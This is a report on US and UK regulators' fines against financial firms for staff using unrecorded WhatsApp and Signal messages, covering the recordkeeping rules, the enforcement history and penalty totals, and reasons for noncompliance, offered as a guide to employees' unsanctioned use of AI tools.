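# What the fines for bankers' unrecorded WhatsApp messages teach about unsanctioned AI use inside firms

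## What are off-channel communications, and what must financial firms keep?

An off-channel communication is a work message sent through a service the firm has not approved and does not record. In a typical banking example, a client asks a banker on WhatsApp whether the bank will still sell a block of bonds at the morning's price. The banker answers yes from a personal phone, and they have a trade. The messages are on their two phones, but the bank's archive, which stores staff email and messages from the bank's own chat system, has no copy.

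Regulators in the US and the UK require financial firms to keep business messages, including those sent on WhatsApp. Between December 2021 and January 2025, US regulators fined about a hundred firms for failing to do so. People now also cite these fines when discussing a newer problem, staff using AI tools that their employers have not approved.

Whether an app is off-channel depends on whether the firm has approved it. *Navigating in Cyberspace* (2024), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, points out that a firm can approve any tool, provided it can capture, archive and monitor what staff send there. A WhatsApp message may therefore be an ordinary business record at one bank and a disciplinary matter at another. The UK position is the same. In its industry newsletter *Market Watch 66* (2021), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, restricts no particular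 technology but expects firms to record whatever they allow.

### Why regulators want the messages

Examiners read a firm's messages on inspections, and investigators demand them when they suspect fraud or market abuse. Clients and firms can also use them as evidence in disputes. If the bonds fall by the afternoon and the client denies agreeing to the price, the best evidence is the exchange, which the bank does not hold. The FCA lists the loss of evidence in such disputes among the risks of unrecorded channels, alongside weaker detection of market abuse. It has also taken action against people who used WhatsApp and other social media to send clients investment recommendations and lists of trades to copy.

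The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, made a similar case when it began the run of fines by settling with JPMorgan's broker-dealer. In the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), the bank acknowledged that its missing messages had delayed SEC staff's access to evidence and in some instances permanently prevented it. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, cited the 2013 foreign exchange scandal as an earlier case of traders using unofficial channels to break the law.

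The SEC has since changed leadership and tone. In April 2026 it said it had identified no direct investor harm in its 95 recordkeeping cases since fiscal year 2022. Within weeks, *Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026), from the Investment Adviser Association and the Investment Company Institute, two trade associations that want lighter rules, cited that statement. The statement is fair about what the cases proved, but it is weaker as evidence that the missing messages were harmless, because investigators cannot look for harm in messages that nobody kept.

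### The American rules

The record-keeping duty depends on the kind of firm. A broker-dealer, which trades securities for customers or on its own account, falls under Rule 17a-4(b)(4) under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The current text, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires the firm to keep the originals of all communications it receives and copies of all it sends "relating to its business as such". It must keep them for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The rule expressly includes inter-office communications, so it can cover a text between two traders as well as a text to a client.

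The scope of "business as such" is less clear. The phrase has been in the rule since 1961, but the SEC has never defined it, as the law firm Sidley notes in *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026). The closest guidance is a 2001 SEC release, under which a message's content and audience determine whether it counts, on paper or on screen. The banker's "yes" to a bond sale counts under any reading, but a text about who is bringing the slides is a harder case. Firms and the SEC later disagreed about how broadly the phrase applies.

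Rule 17a-4 does not cover most speech. It mentions recordings of telephone calls only where a separate provision on swaps already requires firms to keep them. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the trade association for US broker-dealers and investment banks, argues in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025) that the drafters left out oral communication on purpose, and that many texts now replace brief phone calls. SIFMA is lobbying for a narrower rule, but the oddity it describes is real. If the banker had phoned the client instead of typing, the rule would usually not have required a record of what was said.

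Investment advisers, which manage money or give advice for a fee, have their own rule, 204-2(a)(7) under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It works from a list. Under *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers* in the eCFR, an adviser must keep written communications about:

- recommendations and advice, whether given or only proposed
- the receipt, disbursement or delivery of funds or securities
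- the placing or execution of orders
- the performance of accounts, portfolios or recommendations

The adviser must keep these for five years from the end of the fiscal year in which it made the last entry. As written, this duty is narrower than the broker-dealer's because it covers only messages on the listed subjects.

Many firms write internal policies that go further than the rule, and regulators can use such a policy against a firm that ignores it. Senvest Management, an adviser that the SEC fined in April 2024, had a policy of keeping every electronic communication its staff sent or received, which Faegre Drinker describe as a substantially broader obligation than the rule's. The SEC found that Senvest had broken both the recordkeeping rule and Rule 206(4)-7, which requires advisers to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations.

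Firms must also supervise their staff, a duty separate from keeping records. The SEC faulted JPMorgan both for the missing messages and for failing reasonably to supervise staff to prevent or detect the violations. Section 203(e)(6) of the Advisers Act protects an adviser from a charge of failing to supervise if it had procedures and a system for applying them that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect violations, and the supervisor had no good reason to think that staff were ignoring them. The recordkeeping rules contain no equivalent defence, and the Investment Adviser Association and Investment Company Institute want the SEC to add one.

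Firms that deal in futures and swaps also answer to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), whose rules parallel the SEC's. On the day of the SEC settlement, the CFTC (2021) announced its own settlement with JPMorgan, which it charged with failing to maintain required records, to produce them promptly on request and to supervise diligently. The same practices had violated both the Securities Exchange Act and the Commodity Exchange Act (Arnston, 2023).

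The SEC may soon change the wording of its two rules. Its July 2026 agenda included proposals to clarify "business as such" and to amend the adviser rule, both expected in October 2026. However, the law firm Proskauer (2026) cautions that most practitioners give such dates little weight.

### The British rule

In the UK, the recording duty depends on the firm's activities. The FCA's *SYSC 10A Recording telephone conversations and electronic communications*, a chapter of the regulator's handbook, applies when a firm arranges deals, deals in investments for itself or for others, manages investments or runs certain funds. It covers telephone calls and written messages, including messages that staff intend to lead to a deal, even if the deal never happens. It does not cover talk about meeting logistics, as the FCA confirmed in its *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025).

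Under SYSC 10A, a firm must take "all reasonable steps" to record relevant conversations and keep relevant messages when staff use equipment that it provides or permits. It must also take all reasonable steps to prevent staff from having those conversations on private equipment that it cannot record. UK regulators took the same approach to voice calls in 2010, when they proposed ending an exemption for mobile phones in the consultation behind policy statement PS10/17. Firms would have to record relevant calls on the handsets they issued, store the recordings for six months, and take reasonable steps to keep such calls off private handsets.

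Because the UK rules require "reasonable steps", a missing message raises the question of what the firm did to prevent the loss, whereas the American rules require a firm to keep the message, and a missing one is a breach on its face. The UK chapter lists much of what a firm should be able to show: a written policy, oversight by senior management, a current list of the people with approved devices, staff training, periodic checks of the records, and a review of the whole arrangement whenever the firm permits a new medium.

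The FCA requires firms to keep the records for five years, or for up to seven if it requests this. Clients can ask for copies, and firms must tell them this before doing business with them. If a client asked for the record of the WhatsApp bond trade, the firm would have none to provide.

### What counts as keeping a record

A firm must store records so that nobody can change them undetected. Under Rule 17a-4(f), a broker-dealer with an electronic archive can either use a format that prevents rewriting and erasure or keep a time-stamped audit trail. The audit trail must log every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, in enough detail for the firm to re-create the original. With either method, the system must automatically check that its storage processes are complete and accurate, and the firm must have a backup or equivalent redundancy and be able to give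 regulators any record immediately on request. A month before it settled with JPMorgan, the SEC (2021) proposed updating the storage requirements, which then dated from 1997.

The rule for advisers is less strict. Rule 204-2(g) requires them to index their records, store a duplicate separately, limit access, and maintain procedures that reasonably safeguard the files against loss, alteration or destruction. The British standard is closer to the stricter American one because firms must use a format in which nobody can alter or delete the original.

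A personal phone meets none of these standards. Its owner can delete a thread, and at Senvest some staff had set their phones to erase messages after 30 days. Some firms tell staff to forward any business messages on their personal phones to the compliance department. This preserves only the messages people remember to forward, and the firm can't tell from its archive whether others are missing.

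### Four duties that people confuse

People discussing these cases tend to confuse four separate jobs: deciding whether to permit a tool, capturing what staff send through it, retaining the captured copy, and supervising the people who use it. A firm can do one of them well and still fail at another.

Firms largely decide for themselves which messaging apps to permit. The American recordkeeping rules do not mention specific apps or require firms to ban any. A firm bans WhatsApp because it cannot record the messages or does not want to pay to do so. British rules come closer to requiring a ban, because firms must keep relevant conversations off private equipment that they cannot record. In both countries, a banker who ignores a ban and confirms a trade on WhatsApp leaves the firm without a record it is required to keep.

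Capture means copying a message into the firm's archive when someone sends or receives it. Capture can fail even on an approved channel. Some of the eleven wholesale banks in the FCA's 2025 review reported that vendor outages interrupted recording, or that data arrived late or not at all. The FCA reminded them that a firm cannot pass its responsibility to the vendor.

Once the copy exists, the firm must keep it unaltered and searchable for the required period. That period is three years for a broker-dealer and five for an adviser, so a firm registered as both could satisfy one rule and break the other if it deleted everything after three years. SIFMA wants three years for both.

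Supervision requires someone to check what staff are doing. A firm that keeps a complete archive but never reviews it may satisfy the retention rule without meeting this duty. SIFMA's proposal depends on this distinction, because it would reduce what firms must retain without changing their supervisory obligations. SIFMA accepts that some firms may then choose to keep messages for longer than the amended rules would require.

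### Unsanctioned AI use

Suppose the same banker pastes the client's message into a chatbot and asks for a polite counter-offer. If the employer has not approved the chatbot, this is unsanctioned AI use, often called "shadow AI". The text the banker types or uploads is a prompt, and the chatbot's reply is an output.

A consumer AI tool is a service that someone uses through a personal account, whose logs the employer cannot see or keep. An enterprise AI tool is one that the employer has bought or built, and whose accounts and logs it controls. Both may run the same model, so their answers may not differ in quality. If an employer permits a consumer tool, its use is sanctioned, but the employer still has no log. Whether the recordkeeping rules cover prompts and outputs is disputed, and SIFMA has asked the SEC to exclude them.

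This report uses the messaging cases as a guide to unsanctioned AI use because in both, staff do real work on a convenient outside service and the employer ends up with no copy. The messaging cases also led to a series of public settlements, which are scarce for AI use, in which firms such as JPMorgan admitted what their staff had done.

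## What did the investigations find, and what did firms pay?

In September 2020 the SEC settled with JonesTrading, a broker-dealer whose employees had used their own phones to text each other and customers about the size of orders, the timing of trades and market prices. Senior managers had done so too. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *SEC Enforcement Turns Focus to Broker-Dealer* (2021), notes that a month earlier SEC examiners had warned firms about business moving to personal devices while staff worked from home. The wider enforcement campaign began fifteen months after the JonesTrading case, with JPMorgan's settlement.

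### JPMorgan, December 2021

CFTC investigators found JPMorgan's messages while investigating some of the bank's trading. They had subpoenaed communications from the bank, then learned from a third party's records that its traders had been texting and using WhatsApp. The CFTC (2021) found that the subpoenas had covered some of those messages. When CFTC staff raised the matter, the bank said it was aware that such use was widespread and longstanding.

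In its SEC settlement, JPMorgan admitted that from January 2018 to November 2020 its employees often discussed securities business on personal devices, by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it preserved none of these messages. The CFTC found that since July 2015 the bank had failed to preserve thousands of messages about commodities and swaps.

JPMorgan's policies prohibited this, but managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose job was to enforce the policies, also used their personal phones for business. The bank admitted that the practice was firm-wide and that staff did not hide it.

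The missing messages also made the bank's answers to the SEC less reliable. During the same period, SEC staff sent JPMorgan subpoenas and voluntary requests in numerous investigations, and the bank frequently responded without searching employees' personal devices. If a bank hands over no texts, investigators can't tell whether employees sent none or the bank didn't search for them.

JPMorgan paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC. The SEC also said it had opened investigations at other firms, and it published an email address for firms that suspected their own records were incomplete.

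### How investigators sampled staff phones

In September 2021, SEC staff began checking whether broker-dealers were keeping records of business messages sent on personal devices, rather than waiting for trading inquiries to turn up texts at the other banks. They asked each firm to collect messages from the phones of a sample of employees, then examined those messages.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs & Co. LLC* (2022) reports that staff asked for the off-channel messages of about 30 senior people and found that every one had sent or received some. Between January 2018 and September 2021, the group exchanged tens of thousands of these messages with colleagues, customers and people at other firms about investment strategy, client meetings and what was happening in the markets. One managing director, who headed a trading desk, had texted with more than 90 business contacts.

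Goldman had told its employees not to do this and required them to attest every year that they were complying. The SEC faulted the firm for having no system to check whether supervisors followed the policy.

The CFTC used samples of similar size. Its order *In the Matter of Nomura Global Financial Products Inc.* describes a sample of thirty employees, from associates to managing directors. The vast majority had broken the bank's policy, as had hundreds of colleagues on their message threads. *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.* reports that the vast majority of thirty employees sampled there had also broken policy, and that the bank's reviews found dozens more who had.

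These samples are good evidence that the practice was common, but weaker evidence of its rate. Each conversation involves at least one other person, so thirty phones can reveal a great deal about a firm. But Goldman's sample consisted of senior people, and "at least some level" of off-channel messaging could describe a banker who sent a handful of texts in almost four years. Not every message mattered legally, either. The CFTC found that "certain" of the messages at Nomura and Bank of America were records the banks had to keep, but did not say what share. The samples may also understate the practice, because a phone contains only the messages its owner has not deleted.

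### Instructions to delete

The CFTC found that traders on one Bank of America swaps desk routinely deleted messages. From about autumn 2015, the traders had a group chat over ordinary text message. In late 2020 or early 2021, the head of the desk, a managing director, told several of them to move to WhatsApp. He also reminded them to delete messages from their phones regularly, as he did himself. In December 2020, one trader told a colleague that the desk used WhatsApp "all the time" and regularly deleted its conversations.

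The reminders became more frequent in early 2021. On a Sunday at the end of February, the desk head phoned a broker at another firm and asked him to delete their messages, which the broker did. In March, after the bank had learned that the CFTC was investigating some of the desk's trading, the desk head started a group chat with three of his traders on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He had one of them set the chat to erase everything after a day. He also asked two outside brokers to switch to Signal.

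In May 2021 CFTC staff told the bank they wanted to speak to him about off-channel messages. He turned off automatic deletion and began telling his traders to use approved channels. The group still exchanged about 250 more messages on Signal before closing the chat in August. In some of them, traders asked for his approval before making a trade. He kept supervising the desk until he resigned in 2022.

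Bank of America neither admitted nor denied this account. It did admit the CFTC's broader findings, including that it had warning of the problem well before 2021. In 2018 it reviewed the messages of eleven employees and found that a co-head of global rates trading had hundreds of messages on unapproved services. The bank also admitted that it could not confirm it had fully answered the CFTC's earlier subpoenas, because some staff routinely deleted business messages.

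In March 2019 the CFTC asked several Nomura traders to preserve their messages. One senior trader, "Trader A" in the order, then deleted WhatsApp messages that his request covered and encouraged others, including the head of his desk, to delete theirs. He later testified falsely that he had complied with the request. Nomura neither admitted nor denied these findings. It did admit that its staff kept using unapproved channels until at least September 2021, two years after it had told the CFTC that the practice was pervasive.

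The CFTC also sued a Nomura trader, alleging that he had manipulated swap prices in 2015 and then deleted WhatsApp messages about his trading. Investment Executive's *CFTC sanctions cover up, dismisses crime* reports that he had to pay $90,000 for making false statements and that the CFTC dismissed its other allegations, including manipulation.

CFTC commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero (2022), in *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Regarding Holding Wall Street Accountable*, said a common theme of the eleven cases announced that September was that senior executives had directed staff to use unauthorised channels and delete messages. The detailed evidence supports a narrower claim. Of the eleven, only Bank of America and Nomura settled without admitting the findings about deletion. The SEC's Goldman order contains no such findings and describes people discussing ordinary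 business on unapproved apps.

The evidence better supports Goldsmith Romero's claim that this habit did not start with the pandemic. The CFTC dated the conduct at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Nomura from 2015, and the SEC's findings on Goldman start in January 2018.

### From Wall Street banks to private equity

The first large set of settlements came in September 2022, when the SEC (2022) charged 16 firms belonging to 11 financial groups. Eight of the groups, including Barclays, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and UBS, paid $125 million each, the same as JPMorgan. Jefferies and Nomura paid $50 million each, and Cantor Fitzgerald paid $10 million. The SEC probably did not set these penalties by counting lost messages, since eight banks are unlikely to have lost the same number.

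The CFTC (2022) fined the same 11 groups on the same day. Seven paid it $75 million each, which brought Goldman's total, for example, to $200 million. Bank of America paid the CFTC the most, $100 million, perhaps because of what had happened on its swaps desk.

In 2023 the cases reached smaller investment banks and the American brokers of foreign banks. HSBC and Scotia Capital settled in May and paid reduced penalties because they had reported themselves. In August the SEC (2023) charged 11 more firms, including the brokers of BNP Paribas, Société Générale and Mizuho, and the advisory firms Houlihan Lokey and Moelis. Wells Fargo paid the most, $125 million. Legal Dive reported that, according to the Wells Fargo order, a head of one investment banking unit had sent and received more than 1,000 business messages off-channel.

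Ten firms followed in September 2023. Interactive Brokers paid the SEC $35 million, and the SEC also charged two investment advisers affiliated with broker-dealers (SEC, 2023). Another 16 firms settled in February 2024, including the brokerage arms of regional banks such as U.S. Bancorp and Huntington (FX News Group, *SEC orders 16 firms to pay $81M in total to settle charges*).

In April 2024, Senvest became the first standalone adviser charged in the campaign, according to Sidley's *SEC Files First Charges Against Standalone Investment Adviser for Off-Channel Communication Recordkeeping* (2024). Every earlier adviser had either been a broker-dealer as well or belonged to a group that had one. The SEC (2024) found that three senior Senvest employees had phones that erased messages after 30 days, and that some staff had traded for their own accounts without the clearance that the firm's code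 of ethics required.

In August 2024, the penalties extended to firms that serve ordinary savers. Ameriprise, Edward Jones, LPL and Raymond James paid $50 million each. The investment bank Haitong International Securities paid the least, $400,000. American Banker's *SEC's latest WhatsApp probe nets $393M from LPL, RayJay and more* lists all the penalties. As in earlier rounds, the firms admitted the facts, according to the SEC's announcement, *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024).

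In September 2024 the SEC extended its fines beyond brokers and advisers to six credit-rating agencies and twelve municipal advisors, which help cities and states issue bonds (ThinkAdvisor, 2024). *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024) reports charges against another twelve brokers and advisers that month. One of the twelve paid nothing, partly because it had reported itself.

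The final group, in January 2025, was mostly private equity managers. According to the SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025), Blackstone's advisers paid $12 million, KKR paid $11 million, and Apollo, Carlyle and TPG paid $8.5 million each. The broker Charles Schwab paid $10 million.

### What the fines add up to

News reports and regulators give different totals for the campaign. The SEC's share can be rebuilt from the announcements.

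| Settlements | Firms charged | SEC penalties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million | SEC |
| September 2022 | 16 | $1.11 billion | SEC |
| May 2023 | 2 | $22.5 million | Legal Dive |
| August 2023 | 11 | $289 million | SEC |
| September 2023 | 10 | $79 million | SEC |
| February 2024 | 16 | $81 million | FX News Group |
| April 2024 | 1 | $6.5 million | SEC |
| August 2024 | 26 | $392.75 million | American Banker |
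| September 2024, rating agencies and municipal advisors | 18 | just over $50 million | ThinkAdvisor |
| September 2024, brokers and advisers | 12 | just over $88 million | SEC |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63.1 million | SEC |

The penalties total about $2.31 billion. This matches the SEC's figure of $2.3 billion since fiscal year 2022, which began in October 2021 and so includes JPMorgan's penalty.

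The other common figure, "more than $3 billion", is correct only if it includes the CFTC's fines. In 2024, American Banker and ThinkAdvisor both attributed the whole sum to the SEC. But American Banker's tally starts with JPMorgan's $200 million and the $1.8 billion of September 2022, both of which combine the two regulators' fines.

The CFTC fined JPMorgan $75 million and the 11 groups $711 million. In August 2023 it fined four banks a combined $260 million: Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Société Générale and Bank of Montreal, whose penalties are listed on the legal news site JD Supra. In August 2024 it fined three firms a combined $85 million. These fines total $1.13 billion, excluding smaller settlements such as the one with Interactive Brokers. The two regulators together therefore collected at least $3.4 billion.

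Counts of firms also vary because a single settlement often covers several affiliates. The table adds up to 125 firms, whereas the SEC reports 95 actions. For example, the 12 firms of January 2025 shared eight penalties. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024), counted more than 80 SEC orders against more than 100 entities by October 2024. The SEC has not always counted the same way. Its tally of 30 actions in August 2023 matches the number of firms, including affiliates, that it had charged by then. "About a hundred firms" is a reasonable shorthand if it means separate businesses rather than legal entities.

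### A smaller British fine

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, imposed the British fine that most resembles the American ones. In August 2023 it fined Morgan Stanley £5.4 million because the bank had not recorded WhatsApp messages in which its energy traders discussed deals on their own phones. Eleven months earlier Morgan Stanley had paid the SEC and the CFTC a combined $200 million, but the two sums are not directly comparable because Ofgem's case concerned only wholesale energy trading. The FCA, which has a much wider remit, has addressed the problem more quietly, through work such as its 2025 review.

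### The SEC changes course

The January 2025 settlements came a week before a change of administration in Washington. In *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*, the law firm White & Case predicted that the SEC would stop bringing cases about off-channel messages alone, partly because two of its commissioners had already dissented from one. The firm expected such charges to continue as part of larger cases. For example, on the day of the settlements, two Robinhood brokerages agreed to pay $45 million for a long list of violations that included unrecorded messages and weak protection against identity theft.

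The SEC has not announced a comparable group of settlements since. In April 2025, sixteen firms that had already settled asked the SEC to soften their orders, arguing that it had treated them more harshly than others. The SEC refused, according to Private Equity Law Report's *SEC Denies Motion to Amend and Stay Settled Orders Over Off-Channel Communications*.

A year later the SEC disowned the campaign. Its April 2026 statement reporting no direct investor harm accompanied its enforcement results for fiscal year 2025 and is reproduced on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The SEC said that the 95 messaging cases, together with seven about the registration of crypto firms and six about who counts as a securities dealer, had "produced no investor benefit or protection". It also accused its previous leadership of misinterpreting securities law, misallocating resources and favouring the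 number of cases over investor protection.

This argument has some merit. Many of the messages from the sampled phones survived, and investigators had tens of thousands of them from Goldman alone. If those had been full of fraud, the SEC would probably have said so. But its staff collected them to test recordkeeping, and the settlements were based on firms having broken a rule and probably deprived investigators of evidence, whether or not anyone lost money. The SEC's new leadership has not withdrawn those findings, but it has decided that they did not justify $2.3 billion in penalties. Its statement also leaves out the CFTC's cases, where the evidence of deliberate deletion is strongest.

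The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, has continued to bring cases against broker-dealers. In January 2026 it fined the brokerage Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000. Sullivan (2026) contrasted the two regulators in an August headline, *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*. FINRA's authority covers brokers but not investment advisers, so the private equity managers in the SEC's last group have no equivalent second regulator.

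## Why did bankers keep using WhatsApp when it was banned?

The settlements provide good evidence of who texted, on which apps and for how long, but little evidence of why. Investigators needed to prove only that business messages were missing, so they rarely had to establish what a sender was thinking. The orders also hardly mention employees who followed the policy, so nobody can work out from them why some employees broke it and others didn't.

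Bankers, lawyers, regulators and software companies have offered different explanations, most of which can be true at once. A trader may text on WhatsApp both because a client started the conversation there and because the head of the desk uses it too.

### Clients, missing tools and senior staff

Clients often choose the app. A few months after JPMorgan settled, American Banker's *WhatsApp is off-limits to bankers. So why do they keep using it?* put the question to Caitlin Long, a Wall Street veteran who runs Custodia Bank in Wyoming. She thought many employees were replying by reflex to clients, who have no reason to avoid WhatsApp because they have no duty to keep their messages. Brandon Carl, who had worked at Nomura and Bank of America before joining the compliance software company Smarsh, said firms were receiving more than one request a week to support a new channel and feared that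 clients they turned down would go to a competitor. Clients may also be friends, as Raconteur points out, so personal and business messages can end up in the same thread.

Four of the five people American Banker interviewed worked for companies that sell messaging or compliance software, and these companies gain if banks believe that clients will insist on WhatsApp. Client demand also can't explain messages between colleagues. The CFTC found that JPMorgan staff used unapproved channels internally as well as externally, and the head of Bank of America's swaps desk moved his own traders to Signal.

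A second explanation is that banks banned texting without providing an approved way to text. The law firm Debevoise argues in *One of the Biggest AI Risks Is Not Letting Employees Use AI* (2025) that blanket bans unintentionally led staff to message in secret. Debevoise offers no data, and it wrote the article to persuade firms to approve AI tools. But bans were common. Risk.net's *Clients versus compliance* reported that most banks had responded to the fines with an outright ban. In a survey cited in City AM's *Banks struggle on compliance with staff Whatsapp bans*, 59% of firms banned WhatsApp in 2023 and 43.5% in 2024.

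Firms disagree about whether bans work. In City AM's 2024 figures, about half of respondents thought a ban effectively reduced compliance risk. In *Channel bans and unclear plans*, a survey by Global Relay, which sells message archiving, only 2.6% strongly believed in bans and another 12.8% somewhat agreed. Global Relay's percentages are consistent with a sample of 39 people, in which case the 2.6% is one person.

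A ban can make the approved tools less useful. HSBC removed WhatsApp from work phones and considered blocking ordinary text messages on them too, according to Fortune (2023). But the misuse had taken place on personal devices. Blocking texts on work phones would not affect those devices, and would give staff another reason to use them.

The best evidence that a lack of approved tools wasn't the cause comes from Qatalyst, the investment bank that paid no penalty in September 2024. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, it had adopted compliant text messaging early, yet its staff still broke the rules. The SEC said that senior leaders were involved and that the breaches continued after the JPMorgan case. In Britain, the FCA reviewed eleven banks and found that staff had more approved applications to choose from than before, and that all eleven banks had improved their processes over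 two years. Eight of them still reported a total of 178 breaches of their own policies in the preceding 12 months.

Supplying an approved tool is not enough to keep bankers off WhatsApp, although a bad tool may be part of the problem. One transcription service in the FCA's review was largely inaccurate, and the regulator warned that poor service can discourage staff from using recorded channels. An approved texting app is also of little use if the client won't install it.

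The third explanation is that senior staff broke the ban too. At JPMorgan, the supervisors who should have enforced it were breaking it, and in the FCA's review 41% of breaches involved someone at director grade or above. We can't tell from that figure whether directors broke the policy more often than juniors did without knowing how many directors these banks employ. Directors may also text more because they have more clients.

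The swaps desk at Bank of America is better evidence that seniors influence juniors. Its traders used the Signal chat to ask the head of the desk to approve trades. A trader who refused to join would have had to get approval some other way and explain why to the person who set up the chat. This is one desk, and the bank neither admitted nor denied the account, but it shows how a junior could find the official policy harder to follow than the boss's instructions.

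### Weak detection and few personal penalties

A bank can search messages on its own systems, but it usually cannot see a personal phone unless the owner hands it over. One respondent told Global Relay that their firm banned personal devices but had "no way of monitoring whether this is being adhered to". The FCA was similarly limited because it relied on the breaches that banks reported and did not collect phones. It cautioned that a high count may reflect good detection. Three banks accounted for 131 of the 178 breaches, and three others reported none.

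However, poor detection cannot explain why the practice survived where managers already knew about it. JPMorgan's staff did not hide their texting. In 2018, Bank of America found hundreds of a senior trader's off-channel messages, and the practice continued for years. Employees in these cases could be fairly sure of being noticed but had little to fear, because the people who noticed were unlikely to act.

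The regulators' penalties did not change this directly, because firms paid them. The CFTC pursued one Nomura trader personally, but for alleged manipulation and for false or misleading statements about deleting messages, not for using WhatsApp. Banks could discipline their own staff, and those in the FCA's review listed punishments from a policy reminder to dismissal, but the FCA found no evidence that they had imposed the most severe ones. This may have been reasonable, since a breach of a bank's policy is not always a breach of the FCA's rules, and some of the 178 breaches were minor, such as one involving a group of interns.

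For a long time, firms had little to fear either. Robert Cruz of Smarsh told American Banker that banks hadn't made the problem a priority because they thought regulators were unlikely to act and any fine would be small. The SEC had fined Morgan Stanley $15 million in 2006 after an earlier look at the industry's recordkeeping, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan bosses addicted to WhatsApp fuel $200 million in fines*. JPMorgan's later SEC penalty was more than eight times as large.

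### The pandemic, unclear rules and concealment

When the first fines arrived, many people blamed remote work. American Banker argued that staff working from home no longer felt social pressure from colleagues around them to follow the rules. Shiran Weitzman, who runs the compliance software company Shield, told the paper that texting felt natural at home. A Boston University law review note, *The J.P. Morgan Scandal and What It Means for the Future*, said the pandemic had intensified an existing struggle between regulators and banks over employees' messages.

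The pandemic cannot have started the practice, since 26 of the 35 months covered by the SEC's findings against JPMorgan came before March 2020. The volume of messages may well have risen once staff began working from home, but the regulators published no monthly counts to confirm it.

Earlier research makes such a rise plausible. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, a table of 53 studies on deterrence at work, includes two surveys of this kind. D'Arcy and Hovav (2009) found that computer monitoring had less influence on employees who spent more working days outside the office. D'Arcy and Devaraj (2012) found that people who worked away from the office more often were more inclined to misuse their employer's technology. Both surveys predate the pandemic, so their remote workers had not been sent home in an emergency and may have differed from office staff in other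 ways.

Some staff may not have known which messages the rules covered. In September 2024, SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda complained of a "lack of clarity" on this point and argued that penalties can deter people only if they understand what is prohibited, Morgan Lewis reports. A few banks' own policies also did not spell out what employees could do by text, according to Cruz.

This complaint is stronger against the legal rule than against the bans. A banker does not need to know what "business as such" means to understand an instruction not to discuss business on WhatsApp. Goldman's staff attested every year that they were following such an instruction. JPMorgan reminded its employees not to use personal devices for business, and had them search years of their own texts for work messages. Confusion better explains how conversations drift into business. The recordkeeping rules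 don't cover a WhatsApp message arranging lunch with a client, and when the client then asks about a bond, answering in the same thread may not feel like a decision.

Finally, some people wanted no record. The CFTC's findings on deleted messages at Bank of America and Nomura support Long's suspicion that certain traders used back channels on purpose. This cannot have been the usual motive at JPMorgan, where people texted openly. How often it was the motive is hard to estimate, because the people best at hiding misconduct leave the fewest messages for investigators to find.

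### A simple model of the choice

A small cost-benefit model can show how these explanations fit together. Suppose a banker is about to answer a client and can use either WhatsApp or the bank's approved channel. The banker chooses WhatsApp when

**B > p × L + (W − A)**

where

- **B** is what the banker gains from using WhatsApp, apart from any saving of effort, such as pleasing a client or staying in the desk's group chat
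- **p** is the chance, as the banker sees it, that the employer will find out and act
- **L** is what the banker would then personally lose, for example part of a bonus
- **W** is the effort of using WhatsApp
- **A** is the effort of using the approved channel

If WhatsApp is easier, W − A is negative and offsets part of the expected penalty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a banker values the benefit of a WhatsApp reply at $10. The chance of punishment is 1 in 1,000 and the punishment would cost $20,000, so the expected penalty is $20. On that comparison alone, the banker should obey the ban. But sending a WhatsApp message takes $1 worth of effort, whereas opening a laptop and logging in to the approved system takes $16. WhatsApp therefore saves $15 worth of effort, which reduces the net cost of breaking the ban to $5. This is less than the $10 benefit, so the banker sends the message.

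The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time. All of the figures are invented.

| Situation | B | p × L | W − A | Right-hand side | WhatsApp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $20 | −$15 | $5 | Yes |
| Regulator fines the bank $125 million, and the bank changes nothing | $10 | $20 | −$15 | $5 | Yes |
| Bank doubles the chance of punishment | $10 | $40 | −$15 | $25 | No |
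| Bank provides easy recorded texting (A = $2) | $10 | $20 | −$1 | $19 | No |
| Same recorded texting, but the boss uses WhatsApp and p falls to 1 in 10,000 | $10 | $2 | −$1 | $1 | Yes |
| Bank blocks texting on work phones (A = $60) | $10 | $20 | −$59 | −$39 | Yes |
| Recorded texting, but the banker wants to hide something (B = $500) | $500 | $20 | −$1 | $19 | Yes |

The $125 million fine does not directly affect the banker's choice because it is not a term in the formula. Even if the bank takes the fine out of the bonus pool, the pool shrinks by the same amount whether or not this banker sends one more message, so the banker still has no reason to stop. The fine matters only if it changes one of the five terms. The bank might respond by checking phones, docking pay or buying a better tool. Bankers who read about the fine might also fear that their own employer will become stricter, which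 would raise their estimate of p or L before the bank has done anything.

The row with the WhatsApp-using boss suggests one way a firm like Qatalyst could buy a good tool early and still have breaches. In the last row, the banker uses WhatsApp to avoid being recorded, so a recorded channel is no substitute and only a much higher expected penalty would work. With these numbers, the expected penalty would have to exceed $501, which means a chance of punishment of roughly 1 in 40.

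### How well does research support the model?

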